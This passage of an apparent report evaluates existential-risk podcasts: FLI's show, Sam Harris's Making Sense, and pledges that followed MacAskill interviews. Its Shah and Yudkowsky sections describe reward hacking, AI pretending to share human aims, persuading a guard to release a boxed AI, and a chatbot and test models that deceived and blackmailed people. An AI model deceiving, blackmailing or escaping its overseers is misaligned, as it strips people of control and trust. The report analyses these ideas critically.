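| None of these | 3 (25%) | 6 (38%) | 0 |
| FLI founders or staff among the guests | 5 (42%) | 1 (6%) | 5 (14%) |

AI was always the largest subject, but until 2022 it shared the show with others. Nuclear weapons took up at least a quarter of the episodes in both earlier years, and as recently as 2024 Docker interviewed Annie Jacobsen about her nuclear war scenario. No later episode in the sample was mainly about nuclear weapons. This fits what Aguirre told Filan, that FLI now thinks about nuclear and biological risks mainly where they overlap with AI. In April 2026, Li-Lian Ang of BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI risks, discussed engineered pandemics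 as one of several dangers that AI could worsen.

Biology was never prominent on the podcast. The Future of Life Institute labels nine of its 225 episodes "Biotech", compared with 103 for AI, 37 for climate and environment, and 20 for nuclear weapons. Not Cool probably accounts for most of the climate total. In October 2021, Filippa Lentzos of King's College London gave one of the few long interviews on biological risk, about laboratory accidents and research that makes germs more dangerous. 80,000 Hours had about three times as many interviews on pandemics.

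The proportion of insiders was high in 2017 partly because the operation was so small. Tegmark discussed his book *Life 3.0*, Aguirre talked about forecasting, and the whole team reviewed the year in December. All five insider episodes in the recent sample date from 2026. Aguirre, by then chief executive, presented FLI's proposals for AI tools under human control, and Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures programme, made two episodes about AI and cancer. The others featured Tegmark, who also makes FLI's case on much larger shows, and the institute's co-founder Meia Chita-Tegmark.

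Grantees are harder to identify because episode notes rarely mention funding. The annual report highlights grants to six organisations in 2024. Judging by the notes, only one of the six, the University of Virginia, employs any of the sample's 36 guests. That guest is the economist Basil Halperin, and the university's $109,564 grant was for a colleague's research. This is a weak test, since FLI has made many other grants. Allies are easier to find. One is Andrea Miotti, who appeared in early 2026 and founded Control AI, which had worked with FLI on a campaign to ban deepfakes.

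The podcast's subjects also follow FLI's campaigns. FLI launched its Protect What's Human campaign in early 2026, and five of that year's 17 sampled episodes were largely about how chatbots affect people's emotions and relationships. One guest, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, discussed family-centred AI policy and drew on Catholic social teaching. A guest like Toscano may reach conservatives who would ignore an interview about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but such interviews take the show further from existential risk.

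### What guests had time to explain

In November 2021 Rohin Shah, who worked on AGI safety at DeepMind, discussed the state of his field on the podcast for an hour and 44 minutes. Much of the first half hour covered two ways training can fail. Suppose a company rewards a cleaning robot whenever its camera sees no dirt. The robot may learn to cover the camera. Researchers call this a failure of outer alignment, because the reward doesn't match what the company wanted. Suppose instead that the reward is right, but all the rubbish in the training rooms happens to be white. The robot may learn to collect white objects and throw away somebody's post. This is a failure of inner alignment, because the robot has learned a different goal from the one the reward was based on.

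A listener who knows the difference can see why describing human wishes better might not be enough to make AI safe. Shah and the host then spent about 20 minutes on the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, and later another nine on why nobody can yet rule one out. A short interview might have had time only for the probability.

In a 67-minute interview, Miotti argued for a worldwide ban on AI systems that could outsmart humans. The length gave him room to explain how a ban might work as well as why he wanted one. An obvious objection is that a country that stopped would fall behind one that didn't. The Future of Life Institute's chapter list shows about nine minutes on a strategy for global regulation and nearly ten on race dynamics and public opinion. Miotti then turned to safeguards, including controls on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.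 If that process ran fast enough, a government might have little time to react before a permitted system led to a forbidden one, so a ban on superintelligence alone could come too late.

### Whether opponents get a hearing

FLI's campaigning affected the podcast's guest list well before FLI called for a pause on AI. FLI supported a United Nations treaty banning nuclear weapons, and the guests on its three nuclear episodes of 2017 included Beatrice Fihn, who led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, and other campaigners. One of the episodes collected statements from scientists and politicians in favour of the ban. No episode had a guest billed as a defender of nuclear deterrence, the policy the treaty's supporters wanted to end.

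The early show regularly interviewed people who were building AI. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, discussed safety research in 2016, and Jan Leike of DeepMind did so in 2019. In March 2022 Amodei returned with his sister Daniela for a two-hour interview about Anthropic, which they had co-founded. Perry asked them why safety researchers should work on large models at all, and how their work affected the race towards more powerful ones. They also spent about nine minutes on what it was like to work at Anthropic and whom it hired, and the episode notes linked to its vacancies.

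Relations with the companies later worsened. In 2024, FLI began publishing an AI Safety Index, in which outside experts found serious shortcomings at all the companies they assessed. None of the 36 recent guests appears to work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Steven Adler, who discussed the AI race in December 2025, is a former OpenAI safety researcher.

Several recent episodes support FLI's position. In a September 2025 episode, Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued that building superintelligence would mean human extinction, and ended by arguing that an international ban is needed. In its November 2025 newsletter, *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again*, FLI asked readers to sign a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence and promoted highlights from the Soares interview.

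Some episodes present opposing views. Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build AGI, was a guest in May 2025. In 2024 Dan Faggella discussed whether humanity should eventually create AGI, which some of FLI's allies would flatly reject. The economist Robin Hanson, a long-standing sceptic of the usual case for AI risk, talked in November 2022 about when people should begin to worry and whether the AI boom at the time differed from earlier ones. Halperin's interview also gave sceptics an argument. If investors expected AI to transform the economy soon, interest rates should probably rise, so low rates would suggest that they don't expect it.

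Opponents of regulation are harder to find. No title in the recent sample announces a case against licensing or a ban. In April 2026 Peter Wildeford argued that AI is not a "normal technology". The best-known defenders of the view that it is, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, are not among the 36 guests. Listeners do hear some disagreement about policy. Charlie Bullock presented a milder approach than Miotti's, with governments preparing for several possible futures by hiring technical staff, testing models and requiring transparency. But listeners are much more likely to hear guests propose different kinds of regulation than argue that regulation would do more harm than good.

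The episode notes for Aguirre and Chita-Tegmark state their positions at FLI, so listeners can take those ties into account. The published summary of Miotti's episode names Control AI but doesn't mention that FLI and Control AI have campaigned together.

### Audience and influence

FLI does not appear to have published download figures, listening hours or a YouTube total for the podcast, so its audience can't be compared with the yearly figures from 80,000 Hours. In the annual report, FLI says only that the show reached new audiences worldwide. It reports more than 75 million views for its two short films on autonomous weapons, but for the podcast it gives the number of guests, "over 100" in five years. It also reports more than 70,000 newsletter subscribers, though many of them may never have listened to an episode.

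The institute has occasionally named its most popular episodes, without giving audience figures. In 2018 these were a discussion among six experts about killer robots and an interview with the astronomer Martin Rees. For Not Cool, they were the episodes with Tim Lenton on climate tipping points and John Cook on misinformation.

No recruit, donor or official seems to have publicly credited the podcast with influencing a decision. Listeners quoted on the Future of Life Institute (FLI) website praise the guests and Perry's questions, and one says they learn something new each time, but none mentions a new job or a donation. Officials have appeared as guests, but this doesn't show that the interviews influenced any government. FLI says it helped shape the European Union's AI Act through years of policy work.

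Listeners' donations to FLI must also have been small, at least in 2024. Perry's episode notes used to include requests for donations, but the institute's total income that year was about $85,000, or 0.5% of what it spent.

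## Sam Harris's Making Sense on threats to humanity

Sam Harris is an American author with a doctorate in neuroscience who became famous in the 2000s for his books against religion. He started his podcast in 2013 as Waking Up and later renamed it Making Sense. Its usual subjects are politics, religion, ethics and the mind. Harris took up existential risk on an existing show whose listeners had mostly come for other subjects, whereas 80,000 Hours and FLI set up podcasts to advance work they were already doing.

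### The audience and the paywall

Harris does not appear to have published download or paid-subscriber figures. Summify, a site that summarises videos, listed 849,000 subscribers for his YouTube channel in early 2026. That is more than six times the about 127,000 followers that 80,000 Hours counted for its podcast in November 2025, and it excludes people who follow Harris only in an audio app. Subscriber counts are a poor guide to how many people heard a particular interview.

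The show carries no advertising. In 2015, episodes ended with a request for voluntary support and a link to a trial membership at Audible, the audiobook company. Harris now sells subscriptions instead. Subscribers get full episodes on a private feed, while the public feed usually has only the first part of an interview. Harris has given free subscriptions to people who say they can't afford one. According to the show description, his meditation app, Waking Up, has a similar policy and gives at least 10% of its profits to charity.

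With this model, Harris doesn't have to worry whether advertisers like two hours on human extinction, and he can manage with a smaller audience if enough of it pays. But the paywall stops people who are only curious, whom a researcher with an unfamiliar argument most needs to reach. Non-paying visitors to the newsletter platform Substack could hear only a preview of *Countdown to Superintelligence* (Harris, 2025), an interview with the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. They could ask for a free subscription, but someone who has never heard of Kokotajlo has little reason to make the effort.

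Cutting an episode short does more harm to a step-by-step argument than to a loose conversation. Harris's 2018 interview with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky lasts a little over two hours. At 25 minutes they turn to the possibility that a machine could have very strange aims, and at 54 to whether people could keep it under control. The main discussion of why engineers would struggle to give it the right aims starts at 69 minutes, and the case for acting early starts at 82. A listener whose preview stopped after an hour would hear a thought experiment about paperclips but miss most of the reasons for connecting it to real research.

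Some of the interviews are still available outside the paywall. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, published a complete transcript of his interview online as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018). Harris also published a book of selected interviews. Publishers Weekly's *Making Sense*, a review of the book, lists the interview with Nick Bostrom as a highlight.

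### How Harris came to the subject

In January 2015 Harris attended an AI safety conference that FLI organised in Puerto Rico. That September he told Max Tegmark, in an interview that Waking Up later transcribed as *The Multiverse & You (& You & You & You…)* (2016), that he had arrived as "an utter novice". He had more or less ignored AI because he believed the rumours that it was a scientific dead end, until he heard Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking worry about it in public. He also recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* to his listeners several times.

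Harris soon argued the case himself, and by the time he interviewed other researchers, he was an advocate as well as a host. In his 2015 essay *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse*, he wrote that superhuman machines were increasingly likely because computers would keep improving and because the human brain already proves that matter can be intelligent. In a 2016 TED talk on the subject, he compared the way a superior machine might treat people with the way people treat ants, which they don't hate but will harm when the ants are in the way (Davey, 2016, *Sam Harris TED Talk*). Tegmark had used the same comparison on the podcast a year earlier. Harris had answered "too bad for the ants" when Tegmark asked what he would do about an anthill on the site of a new hydroelectric dam.

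Harris has no published policy for choosing guests, but the interviews suggest that personal contacts, new books and listener requests guide him. He knew Tegmark and Yudkowsky from the Puerto Rico conference. Many guests had a new book, including Toby Ord, whose *The Precipice* came out in 2020. Harris introduced Yudkowsky as "a much requested guest".

The table lists the main interviews on threats to humanity. It leaves out the interviews with William MacAskill, which are best known for the donations that followed, and a 2021 conversation with Sam Bankman-Fried about earning money to give away.

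| Date | Guest | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| September 23, 2015 | Max Tegmark | Cosmology, then AI risk |
| November 23, 2016 | Stuart Russell | AI and its risks |
| August 29, 2017 | Max Tegmark | AI |
| February 2018 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | AI alignment |
| March 18, 2019 | Nick Bostrom | Existential risk |
| April 2019 | Stuart Russell and Alison Gopnik | Essays on AI |
| June 23, 2020 | Toby Ord | Existential risk |
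| April 24, 2021 | Rob Reid | Engineered pandemics |
| 2023 | Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus | The limits and dangers of AI |
| September 30, 2024 | Nick Bostrom | The future with advanced AI |
| June 12, 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo | The *AI 2027* scenario |
| September 16, 2025 | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | The case against superintelligence |
| March 11, 2026 | Rob Reid | Biosecurity |
| April 10, 2026 | Tristan Harris | The race to build AI |

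The 14 interviews are a small part of a show that had reached episode 469 by April 2026. Nine of them were mainly about AI. Nuclear war gets less time, but it is the subject of *Making Sense of Existential Threat and Nuclear War*, a documentary built around past interviews. In it, Harris and the historian Fred Kaplan discuss what might follow a nuclear first strike.

The AI interviews have become more practical. In 2015 Harris and Tegmark discussed whether a machine could outgrow human control. In 2025 Kokotajlo discussed how governments might regulate AI and how anyone would recognise superintelligence when it arrived. In the 2026 episode *Escaping an Anti-Human Future*, the technology ethicist Tristan Harris (no relation) discussed competition between AI companies and whether the United States and China could cooperate on safety.

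### Yudkowsky's argument about a machine's aims

Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, had been writing about the dangers of AI for almost two decades when Harris interviewed him. Harris began by defining intelligence as the ability to meet goals flexibly in many environments. Yudkowsky accepted this definition and made it more precise. If an agent ranks every possible future from worst to best, then the more intelligent it is, the better it is at steering events towards the top of its ranking. Under this definition, the ranking doesn't have to be one that people would like.

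Yudkowsky called the next step the orthogonality thesis, a name he credited to Bostrom. It holds that an AI of any intelligence could pursue almost any goal, even a worthless one, without a flaw in its reasoning. Many people doubt this because they think a machine clever enough to take over the world would notice that making paperclips is pointless. Yudkowsky answered with a story about a powerful visitor from another dimension who offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip it makes. People would find very effective ways to make paperclips. They would also keep growing food, doing research and defending themselves, because these would help them make more. An AI that wanted paperclips for their own sake could follow the same plans.

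Such an AI would only need to work out which actions lead to the most paperclips, a question of fact, and then take them. It would not need mistaken moral beliefs, and it could know everything about human morality and still not act on it.

The thesis shows at most that a capable AI with alien aims is possible. To argue that people might build one, Yudkowsky turned to how AI systems learn. He said he didn't expect anyone to be foolish enough to order a superintelligence to make paperclips, but he worried about failures of inner alignment, in which a system learns a different goal from the intended one. Natural selection "trained" humans to spread their genes, but they ended up wanting many other things and use contraception. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, adjusts a system little by little until it scores well on some measure. Yudkowsky argued that a system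 that became generally intelligent this way would probably not have that measure as its goal either. He thought most of the difficulty would remain even in a task with no moral content, such as making two strawberries that are identical down to the cell without wrecking the world.

A wrong goal is more dangerous because it may be hard to correct. Yudkowsky argued that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate steps, an idea called instrumental convergence. Almost any plan goes better with more resources and fails if somebody switches the planner off. Deceiving the people in charge is useful for the same reason. A con man may lie for money without enjoying it, and an AI could similarly pretend to share human aims until it no longer had to.

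Harris asked why researchers couldn't keep the AI in a "box", cut off from the internet. Yudkowsky described two bets he had made years before with people who were sure they would never let an AI out. He played the AI in an online chat, they played the guard, and he promised to pay one $10 and the other $20 if he failed. Both let him out. The players agreed never to reveal what they had said. Yudkowsky argued that a guard can't prepare for a trick he can't imagine. Two private games with volunteers are weak evidence about how an engineer would guard a dangerous machine, but they make it harder to be certain that nobody could persuade a guard to release an AI.

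The last step in Yudkowsky's argument was that alignment, though probably solvable, would be slow to solve, and a careless team might finish two years before a careful one. He also expected no moment when everybody would agree that the danger had arrived. In experiments where smoke seeps into a room with three people in it, he said, somebody reacts only about a third of the time, because each person sees the others staying calm. A fire alarm helps by letting everyone know that it is acceptable to leave, and he thought there would never be such a signal for AI.

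### What Harris granted and questioned

Harris accepted most of this. He partly disagreed about values, because he thinks that moral questions are ultimately questions of fact and that greater intelligence tends to bring better judgement about some things, such as human wellbeing. But he granted that a system with a strange enough goal could become more intelligent without acquiring good values. Yudkowsky needed only that concession for the orthogonality thesis, so their disagreement about ethics didn't affect the conclusion.

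Harris drew his hardest questions for Yudkowsky from earlier guests. The physicist David Deutsch had told Harris that advanced AIs would be like humanity's children, who would inherit its values and improve on them. Yudkowsky replied that defining intelligence as benevolent doesn't determine what a machine will do. Harris said this was unfair to Deutsch, who thought a disaster was possible but believed people would have to be incredibly stupid to cause one. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson had said he would unplug a troublesome AI or shoot it. Yudkowsky answered that an AI smarter than its guard wouldn't reveal its plans while the guard still had the gun.

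At one point Yudkowsky, the guest, was fairer to the sceptics than Harris was. Harris suggested that many of them secretly think only a biological brain can have general intelligence, which he called a kind of mysticism. Yudkowsky said most sceptics in the field would reject that description. He thought they were picturing today's AI with more skills and couldn't see why anyone would bother teaching it to deceive. In his view, a system that could learn about people on its own would discover the uses of deception without being taught.

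Harris restated the comparison with evolution approvingly rather than testing it, although the argument depends heavily on it. Natural selection can't inspect an animal's motives or decide to change them, whereas engineers can test a system for bad behaviour and retrain it. This may not be enough, particularly if the system has learned to hide its aims, but Harris could have asked how much difference it makes. He also didn't ask where the two-year delay came from, even though much of the urgency depended on it. When he mentioned the common view that the real problem is people misusing safe AI, Yudkowsky said those who hold it were "just wrong", and Harris moved on.

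Towards the end, Yudkowsky said that MIRI had enough money, thanks largely to donors who had invested early in cryptocurrency, but needed engineers. He gave listeners the address of its recruitment page.

When Yudkowsky returned to Making Sense with Soares in 2025, they had real AI behaviour to discuss. The free part of the interview covered a Microsoft chatbot that had tried to blackmail users, and Anthropic's safety tests, in which models deceived and blackmailed people in simulated scenarios. These examples make it much harder to dismiss machine deception as fiction. They are weaker evidence that a future system would have a lasting hidden goal, because a model can behave badly in one scenario without having one. By then, Yudkowsky and Soares were calling for an international ban on superintelligence and were no longer mainly looking for engineers.

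### Why extinction could be worse than its death toll

Yudkowsky took it for granted that losing the future would be terrible, and Ord explained why in June 2020. According to Making Sense's *Existential Risk* (2020), Ord and Harris discussed the philosopher Derek Parfit. In his best-known argument on the subject, Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war, but Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger.

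In a world of 8 billion people, the first war kills 7.92 billion and leaves 80 million. The second also kills those 80 million, so it is only about 1% worse by death toll. But the 80 million survivors of the first war could rebuild. If their descendants lasted another million years, with 100 million births a year, about 100 trillion people would live after the war, and the second war prevents all of those lives.

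To reach Parfit's conclusion, a listener has to accept that distance in time makes no moral difference. Ord and Harris compared it with distance in space. Few people would say that a drowning child matters less because the child is in another country, and Ord argues that being born in another century doesn't make someone matter less either. This supports caring about future people who will exist, but it doesn't settle whether it would be bad if future people never existed.

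The argument for preventing extinction is easiest to resist when it relies on the value of future lives. If everyone died painlessly tonight, nobody would be left to grieve or miss the future, and the people who were never born would have no complaint. Harris and Ord discussed this as the difference between bad things and the absence of good things. A listener may think that a happy life that never begins is no loss to anyone, in which case extinction is bad mainly for the people it kills. Others reply that if a miserable future would be a reason to regret humanity's survival, a happy one should be a reason to want it. Harris also discussed a further difficulty with both Ord and Bostrom, the asymmetry between happiness and suffering. If preventing misery matters much more than creating happiness, a future with a great deal of both might not be worth protecting.

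Harris's own ethics favour Ord's position but do not fully commit him to it. He had told Yudkowsky that every real moral concern comes down to "actual or possible consequences" for conscious creatures. The word "possible" seems to include people who might one day live, but it could also mean only the possible effects on people who will. Harris was the guest on the Future of Life Institute's *Sam Harris on Global Priorities, Existential Risk, and What Matters Most* (2020), released three weeks before the Ord interview. He and Lucas Perry discussed longtermism only after covering why global catastrophic risks are more likely than existential ones, which is a reason to act whatever one thinks about unborn generations.

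Ord also has arguments that don't depend on adding up future lives. If humans are the only intelligent beings in the part of the universe they could ever reach, their extinction might end the only chance anyone has to understand it or do something good with it. Ord calls this humanity's cosmic significance. The argument will appeal to some people who distrust arithmetic about trillions of lives, though it depends on a guess about how rare intelligence is.

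Bostrom's interview, *Will We Destroy the Future?* (2019), dealt more with how a catastrophe might happen. It covered his "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some technology may be so destructive and easy to use that it would almost certainly devastate civilisation by default. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories. If anyone could have made one in a kitchen, cities might not have survived the 20th century. Nobody knows in advance whether the next discovery will be of that kind. Bostrom and Harris discussed whether governments might need "turnkey totalitarianism", a mass surveillance system they would prepare but not switch on until such a discovery appeared. A government that misused it could set up a permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

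### The special on engineered pandemics

Bostrom's worry seems most concrete in biology, and Harris gave biological threats longer treatment than any others except AI. In April 2021 he made a special on them with Rob Reid, a former technology entrepreneur who writes science fiction and hosts his own podcast. According to Making Sense (2021), the special lasts nearly four hours and includes a 100-minute monologue by Reid, split into four parts with discussion between them. This format let Reid write his argument in advance instead of building it out of answers, as a guest does in a normal interview. It also let Harris raise doubts at the end of each part, before the next one relied on it.

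Reid argued that new tools were enabling ever smaller groups, and eventually individuals, to cause a pandemic deliberately. Some mass murderers already expect to die themselves, so deterrence doesn't work on them. Until recently, their weapons limited how many people they could kill, and Reid feared that biology would remove that limit. Making Sense's *Engineering the Apocalypse* describes the danger as "far higher and nearer-term than almost anyone realizes". That is a strong claim about something that has never happened, and its truth depends on how many people would have both the wish and the skill to do it.

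The proposed remedies included screening orders for synthetic DNA, restricting research that makes viruses more dangerous, detecting outbreaks sooner, and developing vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. According to the show's description, these measures are affordable and nearly all of them would also help against natural pandemics. This is a good argument for them, because a year after Covid-19 began, even a government that thought Reid exaggerated the danger from terrorists could want earlier detection and better vaccines. DNA screening is the clearest exception, since it does nothing about a virus that spreads from an animal.

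Lex Fridman, a computer scientist who hosts long interviews about science and technology for a large audience, also heard the special and then recorded a long interview with Reid. In his introduction to the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Rob Reid*, he says that the special left him "floored" and that Harris had told him he absolutely must talk to Reid. Harris's recommendation brought the subject to listeners who might never have paid for Making Sense, though there are no figures for how many of them were new to it.

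An effect on policy is harder to find. DEEP VZN (pronounced "deep vision") was a $125 million programme in which the US Agency for International Development (USAID) planned to collect unknown viruses from wild animals and find out which could threaten people. Supporters hoped this would give vaccine developers a head start. Critics feared that field workers might get infected, and that publishing a list of the most dangerous viruses would help anyone who wanted to start a pandemic. USAID announced the programme in October 2021, six months after the special, and closed it in 2023 after biosecurity researchers objected and officials and senators raised questions. The special may have made some listeners more receptive to those objections, but nothing published appears to connect it with the decision to close the programme.

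Reid discussed DEEP VZN when he returned to the show in March 2026. By then he ran a venture fund called Resilience Reserve with Chris Anderson of TED. The subjects listed in Making Sense's *Privatizing the Apocalypse* (2026) include AI's potential to speed up the development of biological weapons, tools for detecting outbreaks, and scientific habits of openness that could help attackers.

### Whether Harris presses his guests

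Critics often say that Harris seldom presses guests who share his outlook. The Yudkowsky interview partly supports this. Harris raised a series of objections, but most were other people's, and he rarely followed up after Yudkowsky answered. In 2015 he had similarly told Tegmark that Steven Pinker and Lawrence Krauss thought the fears about AI were overblown, and asked him why opinions differed. Tegmark made the useful point that the people who tell others not to worry disagree among themselves, because some think human-level AI is centuries away and others expect it soon but are sure it will go well. Still, this was Tegmark's account of the sceptics, and neither Pinker nor Krauss was there to dispute it.

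In Harris's defence, an unfamiliar argument has to be stated clearly before anyone can usefully attack it, and he is good at helping guests state theirs. Publishers Weekly praised his ability to clarify complex ideas. He has also given sceptics time on the show. The Making Sense (2016) feed lists Deutsch as the guest on November 16, 2016, one week before Russell, so regular listeners could compare the two. Harris defended Deutsch's objection against Yudkowsky more than a year later.

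Separate interviews are only a partial substitute for a debate, because the sceptic can't reply to the next guest. Harris has sometimes put people with different views in the same episode. CHAI's *Stuart Russell and Alison Gopnik Featured in Sam Harris’ Podcast* (2019) announced one such episode, about a collection of essays on AI. Gopnik, a psychologist, had written that four-year-olds learn much better than machines. In the 2023 episode, which Making Sense's *AI* recommends, Russell and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus discussed the limits of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. Marcus doubts that deep learning alone will lead to AGI, but he also worries about AI's dangers and wants governments to regulate it.

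All four guests in the 2025 and 2026 AI interviews listed above think the danger is serious. In *Can We Survive AI?* (2025), two of them, Yudkowsky and Soares, explained why many prominent people in technology remain sceptical.

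## Pledges and donations after Harris's interviews with William MacAskill

William MacAskill has been a guest on Making Sense at least five times. His first two conversations with Harris, in 2016 and 2020, led hundreds of listeners to take the Giving What We Can pledge, a public promise to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities, normally until retirement. This effect is much clearer than any shown for Harris's interviews about AI or pandemics. MacAskill founded Giving What We Can with Toby Ord in Oxford in 2009.

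### The two conversations

The first interview, Making Sense's *Being Good and Doing Good*, came out on August 29, 2016. MacAskill (2016), in *Will MacAskill on the Waking Up podcast with Sam Harris*, listed effective altruism, moral illusions and existential risk among its subjects. The interview persuaded Harris that he should give to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets. He later admitted that neither malaria nor bednets excited him, but accepted that nets were about the cheapest known way to save a life. He set up a monthly donation through the charity evaluator GiveWell so that his giving would no longer depend on his mood. MacAskill described the arrangement as $3,500 for every podcast, enough to save one life.

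In 2020 Harris announced that he would give at least 10% of his income and the Waking Up app would give at least 10% of its profits. According to *Sam Harris takes Giving What We Can pledge for himself*, he credited MacAskill and Ord and spoke about existential risk as well as effective altruism. Waking Up became one of the four founding members of Giving What We Can's Company Pledge.

Harris recorded the second conversation with MacAskill as a series of lessons for the app. At the end of 2020 he also released it on the podcast, outside the paywall, as a holiday message. He began by telling listeners that GiveWell had received more than $500,000 from them after he made a few passing remarks about his malaria donations, and that it expected another $500,000 over the next year from monthly donors. He said hundreds had also taken the 10% pledge and named the podcast or the app as the reason,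 although he had hardly mentioned the pledge on air.

The conversation then moved from a moral argument to practical advice. MacAskill started with the philosopher Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. Almost everyone agrees that a passer-by should wade in, even if it ruins a good suit, and Singer argues that people in rich countries have the same obligation to the very poor. Harris preferred MacAskill's example of someone who kicks down the door of a burning house and rescues a girl. The rescuer would be proud of it for life, and a donor can save someone every year. MacAskill suspected that Singer's argument had won few followers in almost four decades because guilt is a poor motive.

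Harris asked whether homelessness in San Francisco could be as important as poverty in Bangladesh, since a mentally ill addict on the street in a rich city might suffer as much as anyone alive. MacAskill agreed about the suffering, but he had heard that the Bay Area already spent about $50,000 per homeless person, so a lack of money was probably not the main obstacle. A few dollars, by contrast, could spare somebody months of malaria. Harris also worried that MacAskill made generosity look monkish by giving away everything he earned above about £27,000 a year after tax. MacAskill replied that he had cheap tastes and a privileged life and didn't expect others to copy him.

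For people who felt they couldn't afford to give 10% of their income, MacAskill suggested giving away half of every future pay rise. If someone who gives nothing now got a rise from $40,000 to $50,000, they would give $5,000 a year, or 10% of the new salary, and still have $5,000 more to live on. This made a lifelong pledge seem manageable to listeners who accepted the moral argument but worried about paying the rent.

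### How many people pledged

Giving What We Can estimated that more than 600 people had taken the full pledge partly because of the two episodes. About 600 more had signed up for Try Giving, a temporary version now called the Trial Pledge. The estimate relies on a survey that people fill in when they join.

About 800 people who finished the survey said they had found the organisation partly through a podcast. Only 123 of them said which one, and 107 of those (87%) said Harris's. If the same share of the other 677 meant Harris's podcast, that adds about 590 people. The form had no podcast option until October 2020, shortly before the second episode, but about 500 people who joined earlier had mentioned Harris in their answers. The 107, 590 and 500 add up to about 1,200, which matches the estimate of 600 full and 600 trial pledges.

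The 87% is the weakest part of the estimate, because it applies the answers of 15% of the group to everyone else. Harris's fans may have been more likely to type his name than people who only half remembered which show they had heard. GiveWell (2017) had a similar problem when it measured its podcast advertising. Fewer than half of its credit card donors said where they had learned about GiveWell, and it thought podcast listeners might behave differently from other donors. The table shows how much the total changes if Harris's share was lower among people who didn't name a show.

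| Harris's share among the 677 who named no show | People added | Total crediting Harris |
|---|---|---|
| 87%, as in the estimate | 589 | 1,196 |
| 50% | 339 | 946 |
| 25% | 169 | 776 |
| None | 0 | 607 |

About half of the estimate doesn't depend on the extrapolation, because some 600 people mentioned Harris themselves. A share of zero is very unlikely, since effective altruism's own survey found him far ahead of other podcasters. The total is probably closer to the top of the table than the bottom, and it excludes anyone who didn't finish the survey.

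A bigger difficulty is deciding how much credit Harris deserves for each person. People who joined chose 1.8 sources on average, so many of those who heard him had also read a book, talked to a friend or found the website. Dividing credit equally among sources reduces the 1,200 sign-ups to the equivalent of about 670, including about 330 full pledges. Using the lowest total in the table reduces the full pledges to about 170. Equal shares are arbitrary, because an interview may have been decisive for one person and a reminder for another. The survey also doesn't show how many would have pledged eventually without hearing Harris. However, membership seems to have jumped after both episodes, which would be unlikely if the interviews had little effect.

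Even a few hundred pledges was a lot for Giving What We Can, which had about 5,000 members when Harris and MacAskill recorded their second conversation. In 2023 it gained only about 600 new full pledges from all sources.

### Why so many listeners acted

Aaron Gertler, whose job was to help people get involved in effective altruism, suggested three main reasons why the interviews led to pledges and donations: Harris had set an example by making a pledge himself, he rarely endorsed anything, and MacAskill was exceptionally well prepared. Gertler also thought many people came to Harris for ethical advice, which was less true of other popular hosts. MacAskill had also appeared on Tim Ferriss's larger show, but Giving What We Can could trace only eight referrals to it.

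Harris's example probably mattered a good deal. He could describe what giving was like for him, including his boredom with bednets and the "guilty pleasure" of sending money to a struggling family he had heard about on another podcast. This answered the worry that giving this way makes a person miserable or cold, which arguments about cost-effectiveness don't address. Listeners who felt they knew Harris may also have trusted his account more than a charity's.

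The effect of Harris's endorsement is harder to assess. Several minutes of praise for one organisation would have stood out on a show without advertising. But Harris says hundreds of people had taken the pledge before he recommended it at length, so not everyone needed a long endorsement. Many of those early pledgers had presumably heard the 2016 interview, which he recorded before he had pledged anything himself.

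By the second interview, MacAskill had been explaining these ideas for more than five years, and Harris already knew the arguments. They had planned the conversation as separate lessons on causes, careers and personal giving, so a listener could follow it without background. The episode also had an audience interested in ethics and was released for free in December, when many people think about charity. Nobody can tell from one episode which of these advantages another podcast would need to copy.

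### How much of the money went to existential risk

The value of a pledge depends on how long the person keeps giving. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, estimated that the average person who takes the full pledge donates about $100,000 before retiring. Much of that would have gone to charity anyway, some goes to charities that Giving What We Can doesn't consider highly effective, and some arrives decades later. After discounting for all three, Whitfield credited the organisation with about $15,000 per pledge. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* kept that figure and raised its estimate for a Trial Pledge from $2,000 to $5,000.

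At those rates, 600 full pledges and 600 trial ones would be worth about $12 million to effective charities over several decades. The people who took the full pledge would donate about $60 million in total, but most of that isn't counted in the $12 million.

Probably only a small part of the money goes to existential-risk work. Giving What We Can reports in *GWWC's 2020–2022 Impact evaluation* that nearly 60% of recorded donations went to improving human wellbeing and slightly over 10% to "creating a better future", the category that includes existential risk. Slightly under 10% went to animal welfare, and about 20% to several causes or to unknown ones. A tenth of $12 million is $1.2 million. If the unclassified money divides like the rest, the estimate rises to about $1.6 million. With the lowest count above, about 170 pledges of each kind, it falls to between $300,000 and $500,000.

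These percentages describe all of the organisation's donors, and Harris's listeners may have chosen differently. The 2020 conversation gave them more reason to support global health than existential-risk work. Bednets were the main example, and Making Sense didn't list existential risk among the episode's subjects, although MacAskill briefly explained longtermism and said that novel pandemics caused by people were plausibly a thousand times more dangerous than natural risks such as asteroids. He also said that AI and pandemic preparedness needed capable people more than money, while global health could use hundreds of millions of dollars or even billions. Listeners who cared about existential risk and took this advice would have looked for a different job, which pledge figures wouldn't show.

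The known donations to particular charities also suggest that donors favored health. The $500,000 from Harris's listeners went to or through GiveWell, a charity evaluator that then concentrated on global health and poverty. The University of Oxford (2022) reported that the Against Malaria Foundation had received $8.6 million through Giving What We Can's community.

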